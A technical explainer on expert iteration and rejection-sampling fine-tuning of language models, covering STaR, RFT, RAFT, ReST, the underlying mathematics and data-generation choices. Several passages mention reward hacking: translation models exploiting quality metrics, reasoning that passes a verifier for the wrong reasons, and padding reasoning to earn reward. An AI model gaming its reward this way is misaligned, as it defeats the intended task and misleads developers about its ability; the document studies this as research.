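# Expert iteration: fine-tuning a language model on its own selected outputs, and how the way the outputs are generated shapes what it learns

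## Background: training a model on its own best outputs

Expert iteration is a way of training a language model on its own outputs. The developer samples many outputs, scores them, throws away the ones that score badly, trains the model to imitate the rest, and repeats the process with the improved model. Nobody has to write new training examples by hand, but the developer needs a way to tell good outputs from bad ones and a model that already produces good ones at least sometimes.

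The simplest case comes from school mathematics. In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) trained LLaMA-7B, a small open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with known answers. They first trained the model on human-written solutions, and it scored 35.9% on the test problems. Then they had it write 100 solutions to every training problem. A program discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation, and kept only one of any that used the same equations. On average, about 53 of the 100 solutions were correct, and these included about five different ways of solving the problem. The researchers then trained the original LLaMA-7B on the human solutions plus the remaining machine-written ones, and this version scored 41.7%.

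### The basic terms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Together, these probabilities define a distribution over whole outputs for any prompt. This distribution is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from scores for what it does. The simplest way to change a policy is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which the developer supplies example outputs and adjusts the model's parameters to make those outputs more probable. The training step is the same whether the examples come from people or from a model.

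An output's score is its *reward*, and the program or model that assigns the score is the *verifier*. In the GSM8K case, the reward is one or zero. When the reward is a number on a scale, the developer can set a *reward threshold*, the minimum score for entering the training set.

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or action. A *rollout* is everything the model generates in one context window, which is the text the model can consider at once. Each rollout in the GSM8K experiment held a single episode. If a developer showed the model its score and let it try again in the same window, one rollout would hold several episodes.

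Most models that solve problems like these write a *chain of thought*, the intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. Fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce the entire chain, but a typical verifier mainly checks the final answer. If the model misreads the question but reaches the right number by chance, that solution goes into the training set with the good ones.

The *proxy reward* is the score used in training, here a match with the known answer. The *true reward* measures what the designer wanted, presumably something like solving the problem by valid reasoning. *Specification gaming*, or reward hacking, means earning a high proxy reward without doing the intended task. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) describes an example in translation. Models trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, quickly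 learned to exploit weaknesses in two automatic measures of translation quality, which could raise their scores while the translations got worse.

Proxies are often quite rough. For *RAFT*, Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict which of two replies a person would prefer, because conversation has no answer key. It agreed with the human choice on about 75% of held-out pairs, compared with 68% for the alternative they tested. Some of the disagreement is surely noise in the human labels, but the reward model still determines which replies the language model learns to imitate.

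### Tree search as the expert

The name "expert iteration" comes from work on board games. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) splits the learning problem between a tree search, the "expert", and a neural network, the "apprentice". The search looks ahead through possible moves and replies to find a strong move for the current position, and the network then learns to imitate the moves the search finds.

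As *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains, a search can find strong actions from one position but learns nothing that carries over to the next, whereas a network generalises to positions it has never seen. The improved network also guides the next search, so the expert (the search) gets stronger along with the apprentice (the network). Anthony and colleagues tried the method on the board game Hex, and the resulting player beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

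AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, uses the same cycle. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2017) describes a network that takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. The search uses both to decide which lines to explore, then returns its own move probabilities, which are usually better because the search looks ahead. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's and its estimate of the outcome closer to the actual result. Starting from random play, AlphaZero overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training, and it lost none of the 100 games they later played. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

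AlphaZero trains its network to imitate the search's moves even in games that a player lost, because the lookahead has already made those moves better than the network's own first guess. When researchers applied expert iteration to language models, they mostly replaced the lookahead with a filter.

### The model as its own expert

With a language model, the expert is usually the model itself plus a verifier. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) contrast their method with the tree search used by Anthony and colleagues. They sample outputs from the model at a temperature above zero (temperature controls how random the outputs are) and keep those that pass the verifier.

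This expert can outperform the model even though no part of it has more mathematical knowledge than the model does. Suppose a model solves some problem one time in ten. The outputs that pass the check all solve it, and fine-tuning on them makes the model more likely to produce similar outputs.

Expert iteration takes less compute than online reinforcement learning, which has to draw fresh samples continually as the model changes. Here the developer can generate a large batch, score it, and train on it afterwards. Gulcehre et al. and Dong et al. both mention that a person can also check the training set for signs of reward hacking before training begins. This helps only if someone actually reads the data and the reward hacking is visible in the text.

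A filter can only choose among outputs the model already writes, so a problem with no successful attempt contributes nothing to training. When the verifier wrongly accepts an output, a yes-or-no filter adds it to the training data with nothing to distinguish it from the other examples.

### STaR, RFT, RAFT and ReST

In 2022 and 2023, several groups published versions of this loop under different names. The versions have a lot in common and are easiest to tell apart by what each added.

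*STaR* ("Self-Taught Reasoner"; Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) started with a six-billion-parameter model and about ten worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote a chain of thought and an answer for each question. The researchers kept the chains that led to correct answers, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. They name expert iteration as an inspiration and treat the answer check as a kind of expert feedback. They noticed that the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems, because failures provide no training signal.

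Their remedy was *rationalization*. For each problem the model failed, they added the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that leads to it. They removed the hint before training, as if the model had found the solution unaided. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR reached 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned model 30 times larger. In preliminary experiments, however, Singh and colleagues found that rationalization produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning, as one might expect when the model is given the answer in advance.

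Yuan and colleagues called the GSM8K procedure *rejection-sampling fine-tuning* (RFT). They ran a single round and focused on getting varied solutions, and their results suggest that variety matters. LLaMA-33B, a larger model, got nearly 89 of its 100 solutions per problem right, but fewer than three of these were distinct. Training on them left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.5% compared with 54.6% before.

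RAFT applied the loop to human preferences instead of mathematics. Dong and colleagues sample several replies to each prompt, rank them with the reward model and keep only the top one, a rule known as *best-of-n*. Because the ranking is relative, every prompt provides a training example, even if all its replies are bad.

ReST uses an absolute reward threshold and raises it. Gulcehre and colleagues generate a large set of translations in a "Grow" step, then fine-tune several times on smaller, higher-scoring subsets, raising the cut-off from 0.7 towards 0.99 on a scale of zero to one. On German-to-English translation, the average reward (reported out of 100) rose from 70.9 to 77.8 after one Grow step and to 83.1 after a second. PPO reached 71.6 with about as much data as one Grow step. These scores come from the same reward model that did the filtering, so they would prove little about quality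 on their own, but human raters also preferred ReST's translations to those of the ordinary supervised model.

Singh and colleagues then simplified ReST into ReST-EM, named after expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that also alternates between two steps. They dropped the rising threshold, which serves no purpose when the reward is either one or zero, and left out the human-written solutions. In tests with Google's PaLM 2 models on competition mathematics and programming problems, training on filtered model solutions worked better than training on human ones. The gains shrank after a couple of rounds, possibly because the models had begun to overfit a small set of problems.

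| Method | What the developer samples | What survives | Rounds | Model fine-tuned in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | One solution per problem, plus a hinted attempt at each failure | Correct answers | Until accuracy levels off | The original model |
| RFT | Up to 100 solutions per problem | Correct answers, one for each distinct set of equations | One | The original model |
| RAFT | Several replies per prompt | The highest-ranked reply | Until reward levels off | The current model |
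| ReST | Many translations per sentence | Scores above a rising threshold | One or two, each with several fine-tuning steps | The current model |
| ReST-EM | Many solutions per problem | Correct answers | A few | The original model |

The simplest convention is to call any repeated version expert iteration and a single round RFT, but the literature uses the terms more loosely. Manning's *Rejection Sampling*, a textbook chapter on the method, traces the phrase "rejection sampling" to statistics, where it means sampling from an easy distribution and discarding draws to imitate a harder one. RFT no longer implies that a model learns from its own outputs. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025), for example, defines it with a teacher model such as GPT-4 writing the solutions. Such samples are *off-policy* data, meaning that they come from another model, an older version of the same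 model, or a different prompt. *On-policy* data comes from the current model under the prompt used in training.

### Where developers use it now

STaR and its relatives are old by the field's standards but still widely used. *Don't lie to your friends* (2025) describes ReST as common in post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses STaR as its main iterative baseline but criticizes it for often damaging calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

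Expert iteration is now often used within longer training pipelines that also include reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made this arrangement well known. DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason well, sampled solutions from that model, and kept the good ones. It then fine-tuned its base model on those solutions before another stage of reinforcement learning.

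Tencent's robotics researchers followed the same pattern in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (July 2026), a report on a model that interprets images and plans actions for robots. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, they sampled four chains of thought for each question and applied three filters. The answer had to satisfy the same kind of reward as in reinforcement learning, a second language model had to judge the reasoning coherent and grounded in the image, and the researchers favoured questions on which the surviving attempts agreed. About a million examples passed the filters.

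They went back to the pre-trained checkpoint instead of continuing to train the model that had written those examples. They fine-tuned the checkpoint on the new corpus together with ordinary question-and-answer data, then began the second stage of reinforcement learning. They started again from the checkpoint because the first stage's output mixes correct reasoning with spurious reasoning and covers a narrow range, and they wanted a model that had the reasoning without the narrowness. They did this once, which was enough for their purposes.

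The preference for agreement is meant to screen out lucky guesses. *Don't lie to your friends* trains groups of cooperating models that can either answer a question or search for information. For the same reason, it first identifies sequences of actions that reliably earn a good reward, then picks the best rollout that follows one of them.

Another large use of RFT is training software agents, which are models that read a code base, edit files and run commands over many steps. The verifier is the project's own test suite. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, describe RFT as a standard method for training these agents. They took 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed runs by stronger models from an existing collection and trained a 32-billion-parameter model on different portions of them. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems.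 Before this training, the model solved 7.0% of them.

Training on all 10,000 runs raised this to 28.5%. Plain RFT, which drops the failed runs, reached 30.9% with half the data. The best result, 32.2%, came from keeping the failed runs but not training on the steps that another model had marked as harmful. This left the mistakes in the model's context without training it to make them.

When Slinko and colleagues trained on the failed runs alone, the model still solved about 28% of the tasks. So filtering out failed runs added only two or three percentage points, and most of the improvement came from imitating how a stronger model works, even when it fails. Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the whole run, including the steps before the final patch, which the tests don't check.

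The GSM8K experiment at the start of this account shows something similar. LLaMA-7B scored 41.7% after training on its own filtered solutions, but 49.3% when Yuan and colleagues trained it on filtered solutions pooled from several LLaMA models. The pooled data took more sampling (400 or 500 solutions per problem instead of 100) and contained more distinct solutions per problem (about 13 instead of five), but the starting model and the rule for accepting an answer were the same. Two teams with the same model and the same reward can therefore end up with different policies because they generated their data differently. Accuracy is the easiest difference to measure. It is harder to determine which choices in generating the data change what the model learns, including habits that the reward never measured or that scored well for the wrong reasons.

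## One round, step by step: sampling, filtering and imitation

A round of expert iteration has a few steps, and each involves a choice that affects the training data. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) describe their settings in enough detail to use as a reference. They trained Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on GSM8K. Other groups follow much the same procedure with different numerical settings.

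1. Choose the prompts. Havrilla and colleagues use every training question in every round. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, take 1,024 at a time from a pool of about 860,000 mathematics problems.
2. Sample outputs from the current model. Havrilla and colleagues draw 96 per question at a temperature of 1.0, the setting at which samples follow the model's own probabilities. Xiong and colleagues draw four. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, draws 192.
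3. Score the outputs and discard any below the reward threshold. *Never Stop Thinking* (2026), which trains agents that work in a continuous stream instead of in turns, requires every output to pass several checks, including a correct answer and a limit on how much the agent says before giving it.
4. Remove duplicates. Chaudhry removes only exact copies, a looser rule than Yuan and colleagues' one solution per set of equations.
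5. Fine-tune on what remains. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy: for each token of a surviving output, the training adds up the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it, and adjusts the parameters to make the total smaller. The prompt's own tokens usually don't count.
6. Repeat until accuracy on held-out problems stops rising. Havrilla and colleagues reached that point after two rounds with models that had already trained on human-written solutions, and after four with models that had not.

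Implementations differ most in which model the fine-tuning in step 5 starts from. Havrilla and colleagues return to the pretrained base model every round, as STaR does, and call this crucial for the best performance. They still keep the accepted solutions from earlier rounds. Xiong and colleagues and *Never Stop Thinking* continue from the current model. Restarting undoes any damage that earlier rounds did to the parameters, but it can't remove bad habits already in the training examples.

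A sample can also include several attempts at the same problem. *AuXSpec* (2026) trains a model to turn descriptions of programs into formal specifications. Each sample is a chain in which the model writes an output, compiles it and repairs it up to eight times (sixteen in the last round). A judge's objections are added to the context for the next repair. Over three rounds, 4,960 of 12,225 chains passed.

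### The distribution the model learns to imitate

Sampling and filtering together define a new distribution over outputs. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the sampling model gives output y in response to prompt x. Write Z(x) for the *pass rate*, the total probability of all the outputs that reach the threshold. Then each surviving output is a random draw from

q(y|x) = π(y|x) / Z(x) if y passes, and 0 if it fails.

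This is the old policy restricted to passing outputs, with the probabilities scaled up so that they add to one again. Fine-tuning moves the model towards q because the cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's distribution matches the one that produced the data. (Removing duplicates changes the target a little. An output that the model wrote thirty times now counts once, which matters for short answers and hardly at all for long chains of thought, where exact copies are rare.)

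Dividing by Z(x) preserves the relative probabilities of passing outputs, so an accepted solution that was three times as likely as another under the old policy is still three times as likely under q. It also multiplies the probability of every accepted output by 1/Z(x), which is a factor of twenty at a pass rate of 5%. The same factor applies to sound reasoning and to a trick that fools the verifier, which is how a rare trick can spread.

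The usual measure of how far q has moved from π is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, the average of log(q/π) over outputs drawn from q. Here the calculation is short. Every output that q can produce has the same ratio q/π, namely 1/Z(x), so the average is

KL(q‖π) = −log Z(x).

With natural logarithms, this distance is 0.22 for a prompt that the model solves 80% of the time and 3.0 for one that it solves 5% of the time. It is the smallest possible distance from π for a policy that always passes, and any other such policy is further away by exactly its KL divergence from q. In this sense, filtering targets the smallest change that would make the model succeed every time, though that change is still large on a hard prompt.

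Best-of-n, the rule that RAFT uses, behaves differently, because the size of the move depends mainly on n. Suppose that all outputs have different scores and that no single output is very likely. Give each output a rank u between 0 and 1, according to the share of the model's outputs that score below it. Ordinary samples have ranks spread evenly over that range. The best of n samples has a rank with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging the logarithm of that density gives a KL divergence of

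log n − (n−1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 for n = 4 and 3.6 for n = 100. The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), though many papers used it as if it were exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Selection can at most return the good output every time, which is a KL divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n samples. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound another way and extends it to other measures of distance.

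The formula can be very inaccurate when rewards are one or zero. If the developer picks at random among the samples that pass, best-of-n moves the policy no further than q, so the KL divergence never exceeds −log Z(x).

A real model gets only part of the way to q in one round. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on counting problems with a single integer answer. On new problems, accuracy on random samples rose from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, depending on the training prompts. Accuracy under greedy decoding, where the model always takes its most probable next token, changed little, from 67.3% to between 65.9% and 69.6%. Imitating q should have roughly this effect. If the model's most probable output already passes the filter, it remains the most probable, and filtering mainly removes the failures.

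The model also learns whatever else the passing outputs have in common. Chaudhry's verifier gave zero to any output that hit the length limit, and after training, fewer outputs hit it and more ended with a clearly marked answer. In a control run with reinforcement learning, Chaudhry rewarded the model for stating any answer within the length limit, right or wrong, and its sampled accuracy rose even further, to 60.3%. So the gain from filtering may come largely from tidier formatting.

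### The link to policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust a model's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward. With a reward of one or zero, the expected reward on a prompt is simply the pass rate Z(x). REINFORCE, the classic method of this kind, estimates the direction from samples. Write p(y|x) for the model in training, which starts out identical to π if the developer continues from the current model, and R(y) for the reward. Then

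∇Z(x) = the average, over all samples, of R(y) · ∇log p(y|x).

Here ∇ means the gradient, the direction in parameter space in which a quantity grows fastest. Failures have a reward of zero, so they drop out of the sum and leave the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the passing outputs, apart from a constant factor. So if the developer pools the passing samples from all prompts and fine-tunes on them, the first step goes in the REINFORCE direction.

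*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) accordingly treats RAFT and its relatives as a special case of REINFORCE. The appendix of *DeepSeekMath* (2024) expresses the same relationship by multiplying each output's gradient by a coefficient, which is one for correct outputs and zero for incorrect ones. The match is approximate because its version of the loss also divides by the length of each output, so a token in a long solution counts for less than a token in a short one.

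Now suppose that the developer keeps the same number of passing outputs for every prompt. Each prompt then contributes the average gradient over its successes, and this turns out to be the gradient of a different quantity:

∇log Z(x) = ∇Z(x) / Z(x) = the average, over passing samples only, of ∇log p(y|x).

The first equality is the rule for differentiating a logarithm. The second holds because dividing by Z(x) turns an average over all samples into an average over the ones that pass. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both derive this result. Training on all the passing samples pooled together therefore raises the average pass rate, while training on an equal number from each prompt raises the average logarithm of the pass rate. With the logarithm, going from 5% to 10% on a hard prompt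 raises the objective as much as going from 40% to 80% on an easier one.

For example, if the model solves one prompt 80% of the time and another 5% of the time, and the developer draws 100 samples for each, then on average 80 samples pass the filter for the first prompt and 5 for the second.

| | Easy prompt | Hard prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 80% | 5% |
| Survivors from 100 samples | 80 | 5 |
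| Share of the data if the developer pools all survivors | 94% | 6% |
| Share if the developer keeps five from each | 50% | 50% |
| Weight on ∇Z(x) when pooling | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on ∇Z(x) with equal numbers | 1.25 | 20 |
| KL divergence of the target from the old policy | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The model has the most to learn from the hard prompt, but that prompt supplies only 6% of the examples. Chaudhry's data had the same imbalance. The model almost never solved 34 of the 100 problems in the mixed training set, and these hard problems supplied only 595 of the 7,961 accepted outputs, or about 7%. Five problems supplied none, even with 192 attempts each.

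Researchers disagree about whether the extra weight on hard prompts is worth having. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer the logarithm to the plain pass rate. With a single prompt, the two objectives are equivalent. With many prompts and a flexible enough model, they have the same best solution, which is to pass every prompt every time. Davis and Recht also doubt that the logarithm should be called "maximum likelihood" when a question has more than one acceptable answer.

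*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* argues for the logarithm, based partly on an experiment with ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The researchers trained an image classifier using only a reward for guessing the right label. With REINFORCE, the classifier made almost no progress from its low initial pass rate, even with many samples per image. Averaging over the successes instead produced results close to those of ordinary supervised training, given enough samples. Davis and Recht's argument is about where training would end up if it continued until no improvement was possible, and they allow that the choice may affect how training gets there. Fine-tuning usually stops long before that point, so I think a developer should worry about the path training takes.

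The hard prompt also needs many samples to get close to its full weight of 20. If the developer draws N outputs per prompt and skips any prompt with no success, the average weight is (1 − (1 − Z)ᴺ)/Z, where Z is the prompt's pass rate. With 100 samples, the hard prompt gets a weight of 19.9. With four samples it gets 3.7, because 81% of the time none of the four passes and the prompt is skipped. With one sample per prompt, every prompt has a weight of 1 and the two rules are the same. *SERA* (2026) analyses a closely related method, finds that prompts with low pass rates lose weight in the same way, and gives those prompts a larger share of the samples.

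All of this describes the first step of fine-tuning. After that, REINFORCE would draw new samples from the changed model, whereas expert iteration keeps training on the old ones. Chaudhry's run on the mixed prompts took 1,992 steps on a single batch of samples. Xiong and colleagues point out that the data become off-policy as soon as the model changes. To correct for this, they weighted each token by the ratio of its new probability to its old one and clipped extreme ratios. This raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 52.3% with plain RAFT to 56.1%. Weighting without clipping did worse than no correction. If the developer restarts from the base model, even the first step is not a REINFORCE step, because the samples come from a different policy.

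### What the loss ignores

Fine-tuning only on outputs that pass the filter gives the model no direct signal that a particular step in a failed output was wrong. Failed outputs lose probability only because other outputs gain it. GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each output with others for the same prompt, also trains on failed outputs, and it beat RFT by 8 to 11 points in Chaudhry's tests.

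Leaving failures out makes training more stable. As *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains, an objective with only positive examples has an upper limit, because no output can have a probability above one. Adding negative examples removes that limit. Training can then lower the probability of a bad output indefinitely, which can wreck the model when the data is old.

The loss also doesn't depend on how far above the threshold an output scored. With a threshold of 0.7, a translation that scores 0.71 counts as much as one that scores 0.99. A developer can raise the threshold, as ReST does, or include better outputs more often in the training set, as in *Automatic Curriculum Expert Iteration for Reliable LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2024).

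Zhao and colleagues wanted a model to say "I don't know" only after a serious attempt at the problem. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. A refusal earns a reward between the two, which is negative if the model took fewer reasoning steps than the initial model's average and positive if it took more. They resample the outputs according to these rewards, drop the confident wrong answers and fine-tune on the rest. When progress stops, they change the reward so that the model has to reason for longer before a refusal earns a positive reward. Precision improved by 10 to 24% over the methods they compared, with the model declining 18 to 36% of questions. The number of steps is only a rough proxy for effort, though, and a model could presumably earn the same reward by padding its reasoning.

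### What finite data add

If a model could match q exactly, one round would be enough. It would pass every time, however weak it had been at the start. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, take this obvious conflict with practice as their starting point and ask what changes when the training set is finite. Their main result is a guarantee for a single round. With probability at least 1 − δ, the new model's expected reward is at least

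τ · (1 − r · √(2 log(M/δ) / n)).

Here τ is the reward threshold, n is the number of accepted examples, and M is the number of different policies that fine-tuning could select. The factor r is the average pass rate divided by the pass rate on the hardest question. It measures the imbalance in the two-prompt example. When r is large, the accepted data contain few examples of the hardest questions, where they would be most useful. Sampling more answers per question brings r down towards 1 and increases n.

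A better model has more of its outputs accepted, so the next round has more data and a stronger guarantee. For rewards of one or zero, and leaving out some small corrections, the guaranteed accuracy after a round is about 1 − k/√a, where a is the accuracy before it and k shrinks as the number of questions grows. If k were 0.2, for example, a model that starts at 20% would be guaranteed 55% after one round, 73% after two and 77% after three, where the guarantee stops rising. A model that starts at 3% would have too few accepted examples for any guarantee, and one that starts at 90% would be guaranteed only 79%, which is below its starting accuracy. The guarantee is therefore most useful for tasks of moderate difficulty, and it implies a plateau. *OptProver* (2026), which trains a theorem prover with expert iteration, reports a similar pattern, with the largest gain in the first round and smaller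 ones afterwards.

Liu and colleagues' own experiments are mostly consistent with this. On GSM8K, the open model Qwen3-8B's score rose from 27.5% to 30.7% over three rounds of 2,400 questions each. With only 600 questions per round, it fell to 23.5%. Allowing up to 16 answers per question instead of one raised the final score to 32.9%. Llama-3.2-1B fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, and on a set of easy problems the much larger Qwen3-32B fell from 97.9% to 96.7%.

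The changes are modest, and the theory explains the declines only loosely, because a weak guarantee doesn't imply that a model will get worse. The prompts also required a final answer with no steps shown, which explains the low GSM8K scores and means the accepted examples contained no reasoning to imitate. The theory assumes a verifier that makes no mistakes, so it doesn't cover outputs that pass for the wrong reasons.

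In the second half of their theory, Liu and colleagues analyze when it helps to train on easy questions first. They compare two schedules with the same number of questions. One uses a single difficulty level per round, starting with the easiest, and the other uses an even mixture of all levels in every round. An easy first round yields many accepted examples, and the improved model then passes more often on the next level, so the next round yields more data than it would have otherwise.

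The curriculum has a better guarantee than the mixture only if the starting accuracy is in a suitable range and each round has enough questions. Below a critical number of questions, the advantage disappears abruptly. The gap between neighbouring levels also has to be moderate and fairly predictable. If the levels are nearly the same, their order makes little difference, and if they are far apart, success on one does little to help with the next. But the theorem compares two lower bounds, so it doesn't prove that the curriculum will produce the better model.

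In the experiments, the curriculum often beat the mixture. On a synthetic task of finding the shortest path through a graph, with starting accuracies between 35% and 55%, it began to do so at roughly 2,000 to 3,000 questions per round. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B on ten types of problem from DeepMind Mathematics, a collection already sorted into easy, medium and hard. Nine of the ten did best with a partial curriculum, in which each round draws more from one level than from the others. On one type of arithmetic problem, drawing about 87% of each round from a single level beat the even mixture by 17 points, compared with 11 points for a strict curriculum. The strict curriculum did 6.6 points worse than the mixture on finding the nearest integer root. The ten types are a favourable selection, because the researchers had left out those whose levels barely differed or on which the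 schedule made almost no difference.

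## Choosing the prompts, the sampler and the filter

The developer's main choices in generating the data are which problems to sample, which model writes the solutions and which solutions to keep.

### Prompts

When every problem gets the same number of samples, easy problems supply more of the selected outputs than hard ones, as in the earlier two-prompt example. Real collections can contain many of both. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026), a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics solved about 40% of the problems in the DeepMath collection nearly every time it tried them, and nearly always failed on another 18% or so.

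The standard remedy comes from *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which examined a popular set of machine-written solutions to MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Level 5 is the largest group in MATH, but 51.1% of its problems had no solution in the machine-written set, and it supplied only 10.5% of that set's examples.

Tong and colleagues therefore set a quota of correct solutions for each problem and kept sampling until they filled it. Under their "Uniform" rule, the quota is 40 for every problem. Under their "Prop2Diff" rule, it is proportional to the share of attempts that fail, up to 192 for the hardest problems. They compared both rules with ordinary sampling, using about 590,000 examples each time, so the differences come from the mix of problems, not the amount of data. The scores are average accuracies on six mathematics tests.

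| Model trained | Equal samples per problem | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained the most, mainly on hard tests (nearly seven points on MATH with Prop2Diff). On the easy GSM8K problems, Prop2Diff did slightly worse than ordinary sampling with all four models. Tong and colleagues suspect that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems, in which case new problems would help them more than new solutions.

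Hard problems also seem to need more examples each. With small training sets, ensuring that every easy problem had a machine-written solution raised GSM8K accuracy by about eight points, but doing the same for hard problems made little difference on MATH.

Filling the quotas takes a lot of computation. Tong and colleagues drew about 150 million solutions to meet the target for over 95% of problems, and this took 160 days of computing on a single A100 processor. They estimate that meeting it for 90% would have taken about 5 million samples with Uniform and just over 15 million with Prop2Diff. Most of the computation therefore went to a few very hard problems.

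Later work keeps the idea but varies the number of attempts per problem. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) makes two attempts at every problem, then ten at those that remain, then a hundred at those still left. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains a model to formulate optimisation problems, and found that drawing half of the training problems from the hard group worked better than drawing half from the easy or medium group. *QueST* (2025) applies rejection fine-tuning to the model that writes the problems. It samples several candidate problems, has a model solve each one repeatedly, and keeps the candidate whose solutions disagree most. Disagreement is a reasonable sign of difficulty, though a badly worded problem would presumably produce it too.

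Repeated rounds make the imbalance worse. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, trained a model that reasons about images for five rounds. They restarted from the base model each round, so only the data could carry the imbalance forward. Problems that the model always solved took up a growing share of the training set, while those it solved one time in four gradually dropped out. Drawing 16 samples per problem instead of four gave a 3.9-point lead after the first round, but that lead was gone by the fifth.

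Accepted answers to the hardest problems also became 56.5% shorter by the fifth round. They went from the longest of any difficulty level in the first round to the shortest in the fifth, when they averaged 136 tokens.

Guo and colleagues tried capping the number of solutions per problem, repeating the solutions to hard problems, drawing extra samples for hard problems, and restarting the model from partway through a correct solution. They report an average gain of 3.86 points over ordinary self-improvement. But with Qwen2-VL-7B and eight samples per problem, the largest gain across three test sets was 1.8 points, which came from repeating the solutions to hard problems. Drawing extra samples did slightly worse, so in that setting the balance of problems mattered at least as much as having new text.

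Chaudhry's counting experiments are less encouraging. Training on a mixture of difficulties gave 3.7 points more than training on easy problems alone. But on the hard test problems, the models trained with RFT scored between 23.3% and 29.7%, compared with 29.0% for the untrained model. Dropping every problem that the base model had always solved or always failed in eight attempts did not help either. Some of the problems it had always failed had a few successes among 192 samples, so dropping them removed the rare hard examples that a quota is meant to collect.

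### The sampler

The usual sampler is the current model, which improves from round to round. Chaudhry compared two ways of drawing 192 samples for each of 73 problems. Drawing them all from the base model led to a test accuracy of 66.9%, while drawing 64 in each of three rounds, each time from the latest model, led to 70.1%. The improving model also solved more problems and produced 7,828 training examples instead of 6,653, so the gain may not be due only to sampling from newer models. On problems longer than any in training, the advantage was only 0.3 points.

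A smaller model can also write the training data for a larger one. It uses less compute per attempt, which makes it practical to attempt a hard problem thousands of times. Tong and colleagues used a seven-billion-parameter specialist, DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, to write all their solutions, including those for Llama3-70B. The large model's score on MATH rose from 44.0% with a few worked examples in the prompt to 56.1% after training. They didn't compare these solutions with ones written by Llama3-70B itself, so we can't tell from this experiment which would have been better.

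A stronger teacher can solve problems that the model would never solve itself, however many samples it generated. But the model then has to imitate text it would not have written. Even a teacher's correct solutions are further from the old policy than q, the target when the developer filters the model's own samples. *Finetuning with Sampling* (Karan, Chen and Du, 2026) cites earlier findings that a model forgets more of its other abilities the further fine-tuning moves it, measured by KL divergence.

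Their experiments show how large the harm can be. They fine-tuned small Qwen models on expert solutions, then on versions of the same solutions rewritten to be more like the model's own text. The expert solutions came from GPT-5 for chemistry and from the datasets themselves for mathematics and medicine. "Other abilities" is an average over tests of subjects outside the training task.

| Task | What the score measures | Before training | Expert text | Rewritten text |
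|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | New task | 34.3% | 61.8% | 66.0% |
| | Other abilities | 59.7% | 52.0% | 58.6% |
| Hard mathematics | New task | 31.5% | 24.3% | 49.5% |
| | Other abilities | 42.2% | 38.9% | 42.0% |
| Medicine | New task | 35.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% |
| | Other abilities | 59.7% | 35.3% | 51.6% |

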